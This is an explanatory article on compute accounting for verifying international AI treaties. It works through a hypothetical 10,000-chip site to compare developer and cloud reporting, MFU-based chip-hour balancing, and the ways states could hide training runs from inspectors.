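# Compute accounting for AI treaty verification, compared with chip-level and data-center monitoring

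## What an agreement on AI compute would have to check

Compute accounting is a proposed method for checking whether a state keeps to an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The inspecting side adds up the computing work the state has reported, compares the total with what the state's known AI chips could have done over the same period, and looks for an explanation of the difference. No agreement of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted several. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements and ways of enforcing them, and noted that they rely largely on control of the hardware.

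Arms-control specialists call this kind of checking verification. United Nations bodies define it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations, and *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses the same definition. That study dealt with weapons, and with how an inspector might establish that software on a military drone had no control over the use of force. The newer proposals apply at a much earlier stage, to the chips on which developers build large models.

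An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers by running a large body of data through the model many times. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Total FLOP measures how much work a training run took, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine can work. "Compute" is shorthand for either quantity. AI chips are processors built to do this arithmetic in bulk, and a cluster is a set of them under one owner's control, normally wired together in a data center.

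*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party whose computing is examined the prover and the party examining it the verifier, terms taken from computer security. Between states, the prover would be a government that is responsible for the companies on its territory. The verifier could be a rival government or an international body.

### Why compute rather than data, algorithms or electricity

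A developer needs several resources to build a large model, and a verifier could in principle keep accounts of any of them. Baker and colleagues compared these resources by how specialized and how bulky they are. Tracking a specialized resource lets the verifier avoid prying into unrelated activity, and a bulky resource is hard to hide.

| Resource | Specialized to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint | Complication |
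|---|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large | Gaming processors can stand in for them at small scale |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small | Small projects use similar datasets |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small | Small projects use similar methods |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium | Many people can learn the work |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large | Tracing a power plant's output to every use is hard |
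| Cooling water | No | Varies | Some data centers use chillers instead |

Data and algorithms are hard to monitor because they have little physical footprint. Both fit on a storage drive and can be copied perfectly, so a state could let inspectors watch one copy of a dataset indefinitely and still not convince anyone that no other copy exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) raises the same difficulty. Electricity is the next best thing to monitor after chips. Large AI data centers draw unusually dense power and often have their own substations, but an owner can avoid both signs by spreading the chips over many buildings, and the same grid also supplies every other electricity user.

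The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* gives further reasons. Chips can be counted, and their speed can be measured. An authority can physically withhold them, which it cannot do with an idea. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips by the Board's figure.

People who make this case often compare chips with nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the features they share: civilian and military uses, high capital costs, measurable quantities, and a concentrated supply chain. It also warns that the analogy has significant limits. One that bears directly on accounting is that computing power is far more dual-use than fissile material, as Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. An inspector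 can learn something about a state's intentions from how highly it has enriched its uranium, but a chip training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions, so counting chips tells the inspector little about how they were used.

Compute is also only a proxy for what models can do, which is what worries states. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so any fixed limit becomes less effective over time. Baker and colleagues accept this and conclude that verification probably cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely, but can be used to oversee the most advanced systems while defences catch up. The method also has trouble at small scales, where consumer hardware can substitute for AI chips. By their count, 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s. They therefore consider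 only what thousands of AI chips can do over several months.

### An example site and rule

A hypothetical case makes the methods easier to compare. A state has declared a site of 10,000 AI chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the same as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The verifier watches the site for 90 days. The agreement requires the state to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

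The most the site could do in that time follows from three numbers:

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A run that just reaches the threshold would use about 13% of the site's peak capacity over the 90 days, so the whole site running at peak could finish it in under 12 days. Real training runs well below peak. At a plausible 40% of peak, the run would occupy the whole site for 29 days, or about 3,200 of its chips for the full 90. Hiding an undeclared run above the threshold would mean concealing a large share of the site's computing, though that is far from impossible. A site of this size draws roughly 10 megawatts, based on figures Koopmanschap and Barten use.

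The threshold has precedents. Four of the compared proposals set numerical limits, three of them at 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above that level, while Miotti and colleagues, and separately Aguirre, would require a licence from that level up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22.

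Some of these drafts also limit speed. Aguirre would require a licence for any cluster above 10^18 FLOP per second and ban any above 10^20, so the example site, at 10^19, would need a licence whatever it ran. A verifier can check a speed limit by identifying and counting chips. The example rule limits a total accumulated over time, so whether the owner of the same 10,000 chips complies depends on what they ran on them.

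### Four questions for the verifier

Baker and colleagues break the verifier's task into four parts, which they call subgoals. Put as questions, with their labels:

- **1.A** Did the prover produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims?
- **1.B** Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require?
- **2.A** Do the prover's declarations account for all large-scale use of its known clusters?
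- **2.B** Does the prover have large clusters that it has not declared, either in hidden data centers or as chips scattered over many places?

If the verifier gets satisfactory answers to all four questions, then the prover has made no large-scale use of compute that breaks the rules. Questions 2.A and 2.B concern undeclared use. For the example site, 2.A is whether somebody ran a secret training job on the 10,000 known chips, and 2.B is whether there is another site.

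In practice, 2.A depends on 1.A, because an operator can hide undeclared work by overstating the work it declares. Suppose the operator reports a single training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to keep the example site busy for the whole 90 days at about 40% of peak. If the run took only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the operator could have used the other 1.2 × 10^25 for something else, and the accounts would still balance. The verifier therefore has to check the declared work before subtracting it from the site's total.

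Not every rule needs all four answers. A cap on how much computing power a state may own needs only 2.B, because it does not matter what the chips are doing. A rule that a company must really run the model it claims to run needs only 1.A. The example rule requires only declaration, so it hardly needs 1.B. It also covers only training. Baker and colleagues argue that for such rules, the verifier need not confirm every detail of a site's inference if it can establish in some other way how much of the compute went into training.

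A cheating state would cheat wherever the four checks are weakest. The chance that the whole system catches a violation is therefore about equal to the chance that the weakest check catches it, and excellent monitoring of known sites adds little if hidden ones are easy to build. The exception is when the state splits the violation between checks. A run that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the declared site and another 6 × 10^24 on hidden chips would exceed the example threshold, though neither half would reach it alone. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the alarm for each check at half the overall limit, which is 5 × 10^24 FLOP in this example. That would catch both halves, but the verifier would have to measure about twice as finely.

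### A state that cheats where it can

How strict the checking has to be depends on how the state being checked is expected to behave. Harack and colleagues assume a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography that they take from Aumann and Lindell (2007). Such a state wants the benefits of the agreement and wants to look compliant, but it will cheat if it expects to get away with it. It can't simply turn inspectors away, because the parties can agree to treat a refusal as a violation.

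Even under this pessimistic assumption, a verifier can deter cheating without being certain to detect it, provided the risk of discovery is high enough. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted a verification system to reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and cancel the benefit. Mittelsteadt adds that a mechanism that falls short of this standard can still do some good if it leaves potential cheaters unsure whether they would escape detection.

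Nitze's condition about timing matters in the example. If the site can finish a forbidden run in a month and the verifier examines the records only at the end of the 90 days, the owner may already have trained the model and copied it elsewhere.

### What the prover has to protect

No government is likely to let inspectors read everything on every machine, although that would be the simplest check. The weights, data and training code of a leading model are worth a great deal to anyone who steals them. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a tradeoff between transparency and security, and arms control has long faced it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspection would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

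Verification therefore places requirements on both the prover and the verifier. For a device that would monitor traffic in and out of a data center, Cankaya and colleagues require that the prover be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and that the verifier be unable to extract the prover's proprietary information through the device. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover submit its declarations to computers that both sides have inspected and that release very little information, at the extreme only a yes or no on compliance. They consider a list of who owns which chips much less sensitive than a record of what the chips ran, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

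The verifier will usually have to infer what the chips were doing from traces of the computation, such as a digest of the data, a power reading or a repeated sample.

### True declarations and complete ones

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, distinguishes between verifying that a state's declaration is correct and verifying that it is complete. Baker and colleagues started from this distinction when they drew up their four questions. Correctness and completeness need different evidence. If the verifier repeats a sample of the example site's declared training run and gets matching results, that is good evidence that the sampled work took place as described, but it does not show what was happening on chips the run did not use.

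Scher and colleagues' draft treaty calls for both rerunning declared workloads to confirm that the declarations are accurate and continuously verifying total chip use on site at declared clusters. If neither gives enough assurance, the prover must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, so inspectors no longer need to determine what the chips are computing.

Completeness is harder to show. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues observe, but no single demonstration proves that a team, a facility or a training run does not exist. The problem is more tractable for compute because the stock of chips is finite. Each block of declared work that the verifier confirms accounts for some of the known chips' time, leaving less for undeclared work. The verifier can therefore check completeness partly by adding up chip time,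 rather than relying only on the absence of evidence.

The arithmetic covers only chips that the verifier knows about. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make such accounts misleading. They add that money and skilled people committed to known production are not available for secret production, which allows a rough estimate of how much could be missing. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden compute out of their design. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that whether verification succeeds depends on finding hidden compute, because a verifier who cannot find hidden facilities monitors only the compute that states choose to show.

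## What reports from developers and data centers show

The least technical way to learn how a state uses its chips is to have the people who run them report it. A developer knows which models it trained and how much computation each one took. A cloud provider, which rents out chips over the internet, knows its customers and how many chip-hours it billed them (a chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The owner of a data center knows how many chips it holds and how fast the cluster is. Several governments have already legally required reporting, but to regulate companies at home rather than to check on each other.

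### How a developer works out its training FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate the computation behind a model. One starts from the model itself. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every piece of text, the estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

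The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and word fragments into which the developer cuts the training text. When the model reads one token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose the operator of the example site trains a model of 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

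6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The agreement would require the state to declare this run.

The other estimate, based on hardware, multiplies the chips' peak capacity over the run, calculated as for the example site, by their average utilization, the share of that peak they achieved. For a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, the Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

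Both formulas rely on figures that the developer reports. If the developer reports 25 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the first formula gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the overstated figure from the earlier example of hidden work. The developer can make the second formula agree by reporting a higher utilization. Ninety days on all 10,000 chips gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 23% utilization and 3 × 10^25 at 39%, and both rates are believable.

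Even honestly reported figures are imprecise by treaty standards. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. On a declared run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that allows an error of 9 × 10^24, nearly the size of the smallest run the example rule covers. Developers must count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they discarded. But they need not count safety evaluations, exploratory research, the training of auxiliary models that score a model's answers, or activation recomputation, where the chips repeat part of a training step to save memory. These exclusions make sense for sorting models by likely capability, but the excluded work also occupies chips, so a site can do much more computing than its truthful reports show.

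### Reporting duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the same level as in the example rule. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, so the notification may be due before training ends. The notification must give the estimated FLOP to two significant figures and explain the method. If a provider fails to notify it, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and impose a fine. The duty applies to companies anywhere in the world, but only if they place a model on the EU market, so a laboratory that trains a model for its own government and never releases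 it in the EU would not have to notify the Commission.

Three US states have adopted laws with a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The threshold mainly determines which developers the laws cover.

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Its threshold counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The main duties that ZwillGen (2025) lists for large developers are to publish a safety framework, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, report incidents and protect whistleblowers; the list does not include reporting training FLOP.

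The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The statement does not have to include training FLOP or cluster size, although the new state office that receives it may demand more information. The governor signed the final version of the law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

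Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers claim. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three that requires a yearly independent third-party audit, starting in 2028. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all the material reasonably needed, but lets the developer require that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies. A treaty inspector might work under similar terms. However, the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its safety framework and met its publication duties, and the bill does not require the auditor to compare training FLOP with chip time.

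None of the three state laws would apply to a 90-day run at the example site, because the site could not reach 10^26 FLOP in that time even at peak. At 40% of peak, the whole site would need about 289 days to reach it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 came closer than any other US rule to requiring the reports a treaty verifier would want. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the order, developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Owners had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. That threshold was about ten times the capacity of the example site. The order also called on US cloud providers to identify foreign customers and to report those who trained very large models. The Department of Commerce proposed rules to implement this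 in early 2024.

Rules that require compute providers to identify their customers are called know-your-customer rules, a term from banking. Regulators need them to find out who is responsible for a training run. A customer can give a false name or rent through a shell company, so a provider may have to find out who ultimately owns the business, as banks do for risky clients. The work is limited because very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

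### What a cloud provider can see

Most customers would not let a cloud provider read their code or data, and providers design their services so that they normally can't. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to examine how much a provider could still learn from records it keeps for billing and maintenance.

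| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
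| The job itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest records for a customer to falsify, and they already put an upper limit on how much computation the customer could have done on the rented chips. If a customer rents 3,200 of the example site's chips for all 90 days, the bill shows about 6.9 million chip-hours. That is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP at peak performance, or about 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak. The provider can tell from the bill that this customer could have trained a model at the threshold, but not whether it did.

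Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. Their term covers only estimating how much computation a customer used, not comparing that amount with declarations. They distinguish a theoretical estimate, which multiplies the number of rented chips by time and chip speed, from an empirical one, which uses measurements such as the chips' counts of executed instructions. The empirical estimate is more accurate, but it is still an upper bound on the computation used for any one job, because some of the operations may not have contributed to that job.

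A provider has to infer what kind of work its chips did from patterns in chip use and network traffic. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among the machines and little traffic to the outside. Programs can learn to recognize such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite Weiss and colleagues (2022), who used machine-level records from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing system to distinguish AI jobs with ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs, in some cases using only power draw.

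These results are encouraging for honest customers but fall short of what a verifier needs. The researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, so the jobs were probably more uniform than those of real customers. Recognizing a model's design is also a different task from telling training from inference. An error rate of 5% would mean about ten wrong verdicts in every 200 large jobs, each a possible false accusation or missed run. Heim and colleagues add that the patterns will change as developers adopt new algorithms and hardware, and that a customer with a strong motive may disguise a job.

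A customer can also stay under the threshold by splitting the work among providers. It could rent the whole example site for a week, complete about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak, save the partly trained model and continue at another provider. After a week at each of five providers, it would have passed 10^25 FLOP, but no provider would have billed it for more than a quarter of that amount. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. Each provider would then see a customer using 10,000 chips at once, fast enough to reach the threshold in a month, and could ask what the chips were for. Providers would also have to report in a common format and share enough information for someone to add up the customer's total.

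### Who stands behind the report

Comparing reports works best when the provider and the customer have different interests, because the regulator may be able to use one's report to catch a lie in the other's. If the customer with 3,200 chips declares nothing, an independent provider has little reason to hide a bill for 6.9 million chip-hours, and the regulator can ask the customer to explain it.

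Under a treaty the prover is a state, which makes the developer's and cloud provider's reports much less independent of each other. A government that owns the provider can have it delete the customer from its records or relabel a training run as scientific computing. The two reports will then agree, but the verifier will learn nothing from their agreement. Heim and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem among companies. Google builds data centers for its own models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to the companies that supplied their chips. Where developer and provider are the same firm or close partners, they see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny and rules to keep the two sides independent, which operating licences could help enforce. Those remedies assume that the government wants accurate reports,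 but under a treaty the government may be responsible for the false ones.

Private ownership of data centers offers only limited protection against a state that wants compute records falsified. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to assist with intelligence work if directed, and the US government has used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to tens of thousands of accounts. Neither example involved false compute records, but both show that states have considerable leverage over providers within their reach. Records from a provider based in another country are more reliable, so the method remains somewhat useful when a state's developers rent chips abroad. However, a state planning a forbidden run would presumably use its own chips.

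The usual reply is that even a state's false reports are useful, because they must be consistent with everything else the verifier can find out. A registry of chip sales may contradict a report that leaves out chips, and measurements of electricity use can disprove a claim that half the example site stood idle. A large fraud also needs the cooperation of engineers, data-center staff and managers, any of whom may reveal it.

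How much this helps depends on what the report misstates. The two false reports just described are fairly easy to disprove because they misstate physical facts. The report that pads a run from 15 trillion tokens to 25 trillion is harder to disprove, because the chips exist, they were busy, and the electricity bill is consistent with the report. Only evidence about the run itself would disprove it, such as the training logs, a repeat of some of the declared work, or testimony from an engineer who knows when training stopped.

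The verifier can make even this lie harder by requiring detailed reports early. If a state has to declare the model's size, the number of tokens and the assigned chips before a run begins, and then report progress every week, it commits to figures before it knows what other evidence the verifier will collect. If it can instead file one total at the end of the 90 days, it can choose a number that makes the accounts balance.

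## Balancing declared work against available chip time

The example site's 10,000 chips supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. To find out how much of that time the declared work explains, the verifier takes four steps:

1. Count the hours for which the chips were active.
2. Verify the declared work and count the operations it required.
3. Convert those operations into chip-hours.
4. Subtract the converted figure from the total. What remains is the residual, the chip time that verified declarations do not explain.

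*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the operator's argument that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. To make this argument, the operator has to report more than the rule requires. If it reported only its training runs above 10^25 FLOP, most of the site's chip time might be left unexplained. It would also have to report its small experiments and the computing it does for customers, which the rule permits.

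Baker and colleagues expect the counting to need little new research. The industry already bills by the chip-hour, and a verifier could put electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. The verifier can calculate the declared operations from the model's design and data, or measure them while rerunning part of the job. The conversion in step 3 is harder because two sites with identical chips can take very different amounts of time to do the same work.

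### The accounting equation

Baker and colleagues give three versions of the method. Option A counts chip-hours and assumes that the operator did its declared work efficiently. Option B estimates how many operations the chips executed from physical measurements such as power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such measurements constrain hidden computation only weakly on their own. Option C credits the operator with the hours in which the chips' power use or data traffic matched what would be expected from the declared work.

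Option A rests on one equation:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed MFU).

Model FLOP are the operations a model needs, each counted once. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes into those operations. The equation rearranges the European Commission's hardware-based estimate to give chip time instead of FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a calculation like the Commission's for audits of cloud providers, who would then check the sum of each customer's jobs against the hours they billed.

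At peak, one chip at the example site does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Suppose the operator is honest, keeps every chip busy for the full 90 days at 40% MFU, and declares all of it, about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier does not know about the 40%. It has seen other operators reach 50% and assumes the same here, so it expects 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP from each chip-hour. The account might look like this:

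| Entry | Model FLOP | Chip-hours at 50% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, 200 billion parameters | 1.80 × 10^25 | 10.0 million |
| Answering customers' questions | 0.90 × 10^25 | 5.0 million |
| Smaller training runs and experiments | 0.41 × 10^25 | 2.3 million |
| Explained by declarations | 3.11 × 10^25 | 17.3 million |
| Available at the site | | 21.6 million |
| Residual | | 4.3 million |

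The declarations account for 80% of the chip-hours. At 50% MFU, the other 20% would be enough for 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so the verifier can conclude that nobody hid a reportable run in those 90 days. It also has no evidence of any smaller hidden work. In this case there was none, and the 4.3 million unexplained hours were spent on declared work that ran more slowly than the verifier assumed.

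When declared work keeps all the chips busy, the arithmetic reduces to a simple rule:

largest hidden run = site's peak capacity × (assumed MFU − actual MFU).

The site's peak capacity over the period is 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so each percentage point of error equals about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An error of 13 points is large enough to hide a run at the threshold. If the verifier sets its alarm at half the threshold, to catch runs split between known and hidden chips, it can tolerate an error of only about 6 points, and the honest operator in the example sets off the alarm.

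### Why the margin shrinks with time and size

The treaty threshold is a fixed total, but the residual grows every day. At the example site it grows by 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day and passes 10^25 after about 116 days. Opening a new account each quarter would not help, because an operator can save a partly trained model and resume the run later. A state could also pool the residuals of two such sites, which total 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP after 90 days, if its engineers can train one model across both.

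The method cannot enforce a threshold this low on a large fleet. A million chips of this kind have a peak capacity of 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP a year, and 10^25 FLOP is about 0.03% of that. The verifier would have to know the fleet's average MFU to within 0.03 percentage points, and no method is nearly that precise. Accounting can enforce a limit only when the forbidden run would use a sizeable share of the capacity it covers. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to confine verification to activities using hundreds of thousands of chips, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

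Another approach is to exempt some chips from the accounting by restricting their connections. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod can still answer text queries, because the questions and answers contain little data. It can't usefully join an ordinary large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. The operator therefore doesn't need to account for the pod's hours, however efficient its chips are. The restriction makes work with images and video more difficult, and new methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

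### When the prover is faster than assumed

An error in the opposite direction can hide undeclared work. If the verifier assumes 40% MFU but the prover has improved its software without disclosing it and reaches 50%, the prover can complete 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work in 17.3 million chip-hours. At the assumed 40%, the verifier calculates that this work took 21.6 million chip-hours, the site's entire supply. The residual is zero, but the prover has 4.3 million chip-hours left, enough for 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work.

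The hidden work is as large as the honest operator's residual, but here the accounts balance perfectly. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume a high MFU, so that a prover gains nothing by being more efficient than it admits. They want the same caution about the chips' peak speed, because a manufacturer in the prover's country might understate it. If the example site's chips were 10% faster than their published rate, a prover at the assumed 50% MFU could hide 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. To check the speed, the verifier could compare the chips with known ones, or strip a sample down layer by layer and scan the circuits.

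The amount of computation that could be hidden also depends on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the prover could train a secret model in 8-bit arithmetic and still use half the peak rate, the 4.3 million unexplained hours would be enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.8 × 10^24. A verifier that used only the 16-bit rate would wrongly clear the site.

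The right MFU depends on the work, the hardware and the software, and Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%. They propose starting from rates that operators have achieved on similar jobs and refining those with theoretical models of the cluster, though they expect significant error to remain. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) shows how much model size alone can matter. It reports 41.5% MFU on a model of 22 billion parameters and 56.3% on one of a trillion, using the same memory-saving techniques. A verifier that expected the larger model's rate from an operator training the smaller one would calculate that the example site had enough unexplained chip time for a hidden run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

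Inference makes the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart note that memory speed often limits text generation more than arithmetic speed does, so much of the chip's computing power goes unused. Suppose half the example site's chips serve customers at 10% MFU. If the verifier assumes 50% for this work too, it can explain only a fifth of those chips' time, leaving enough unexplained time for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

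If the verifier accepts 10% MFU as normal for inference, the accounts balance again. But an operator that has learned to serve the same customers at 20% would have half of those hours free. Training at 50% MFU, it could use them to perform 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost enough for a reportable run. Inefficient work can hide training well because each chip-hour saved on it provides several times as much computation when used for training.

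### Operations the chips repeat

MFU leaves out some of the arithmetic that chips do. After a model processes a piece of text, calculating how to adjust its weights requires intermediate results called activations, which take up a lot of memory. Many developers discard the activations and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them adds two operations per weight for each token to the usual six, an increase of a third.

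Hardware FLOP utilization, or HFU, also counts the repeated operations. Model FLOP depend only on the model and its data, while hardware FLOP also depend on how the developer runs the job. The difference can be small when the chips repeat only selected parts of each step. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* used this technique and reported an HFU of 43.7% and an MFU of 41.5% for the smaller model, and an HFU of 57.0% and an MFU of 56.3% for the larger. With this technique, the ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP is about 1 + s/6h, where s is the length of each training text in tokens and h is the width of the model's layers, so wider models repeat proportionally less.

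Operators can also get these figures wrong by accident. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run whose software reported 26% MFU while measurements on the chips showed 34% utilization. The software's formula had left out a full repeat of the reading step, and its figure rose to 33% once the engineers included it.

In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips execute 1.5 × 10^25 because they repeat many calculations. If the verifier measures executed operations, as in Option B, but credits only the declared model FLOP, an honest operator has to explain the extra 5 × 10^24. If the verifier instead accepts 1.5 executed operations for every declared one, an operator that avoids repetition can use that 5 × 10^24 for undeclared work. Repeating the whole forward pass once would bring the total to only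 1.33 × 10^25, so the verifier would have reason to ask about the rest.

Baker and colleagues would set a maximum ratio of executed to declared operations in advance. The strictest limit, one executed operation per declared operation, would rule out recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. Inference needs no such limit, since its MFU and HFU are normally equal. In Option A, repetition lowers the MFU and becomes part of the uncertainty about the operator's efficiency.

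The treaty must define which operations count. If chips repeat the whole reading step, a run that needs 8 × 10^24 model FLOP executes about 1.07 × 10^25, so whether the operator must declare it depends on which figure the treaty uses. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that such ambiguities create loopholes in laws that rely on compute thresholds.

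### Idle chips, other work and padded declarations

Chips also sit idle when they have failed, are waiting for data, or are held in reserve. If the example site's chips were powered but idle for 10% of the period, that alone would add 2.2 million chip-hours to the residual, enough for 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% MFU. The operator can exclude these hours by cutting the power. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could confirm a shutdown from the site's power draw and knowledge of its backup generators, but cutting power to a whole data center would also stop any unrelated computers inside it.

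The formula for training FLOP doesn't apply to programs that model weather or simulate molecules. Many of these programs also need high-precision numbers, which AI chips handle much more slowly, so the verifier would need a different peak rate. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to ordinary processors where possible. Otherwise the verifier could repeat a sample of a simulation, or classify the program as something other than AI from its code or the way it moves data. For work that isn't sensitive, the operator could show the inspectors what it is doing. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to account for, as Scher and Thiergart explain, because each accepted result is a number that miners can find only by trial and error. The rarer such numbers are, the more computation a miner must have done to find one.

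A dishonest operator can make spare chip-hours appear used by declaring work it did not do. It might run an experiment of 2 × 10^24 FLOP once and declare it five times, which adds 8 × 10^24 FLOP of fictitious work. Every copy would pass a test that only checks whether the declared program produces the declared result. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier search for duplicates and require them to be rare, since an honest operator would normally save a result and reuse it.

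An operator can also pad the declared code with calculations that have no effect on the result and never ran. Baker and colleagues consider this harder to catch than duplicates. They suggest checking the code for useless steps and comparing the model's performance with what is normal for its declared compute. An operator could also claim to have run a large model when it had predicted the model's answers using less compute. To detect this, the verifier can ask for the model's intermediate calculations and check that they match.

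Some false declarations don't change the total chip-hours. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data center for inference while using all of it for one training run. It also warns that a developer could declare successive parts of a single large run as several unrelated runs. Two declared runs of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would each fall below the example threshold, although together they might have trained one model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the declarations account for all the chip-hours, the verifier can find the violation only by examining the work, for instance by checking whether one run started from the weights that the other produced.

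### False alarms

The cautious assumptions that protect the verifier against cheating also count against an honest operator that uses its chips inefficiently. The run with a reported MFU of 26% is a real example. If the whole example site ran at that rate while the verifier assumed 50%, the residual would be large enough to hold 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the threshold. Some operators choose to run less efficiently. For example, a company that promises customers quick replies may process fewer requests at once, which leaves part of each chip's capacity unused.

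Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier use the best MFU that operators achieve in practice instead of a much higher theoretical one. The verifier could also help a slow operator reach that rate, perhaps for payment, since greater efficiency saves electricity. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival, but they consider the gains limited because training at around 50% is already common and nobody can exceed 100%. Even so, going from 40% to 50% would give the rival a quarter more computation from the same chips, and a government might well refuse to help.

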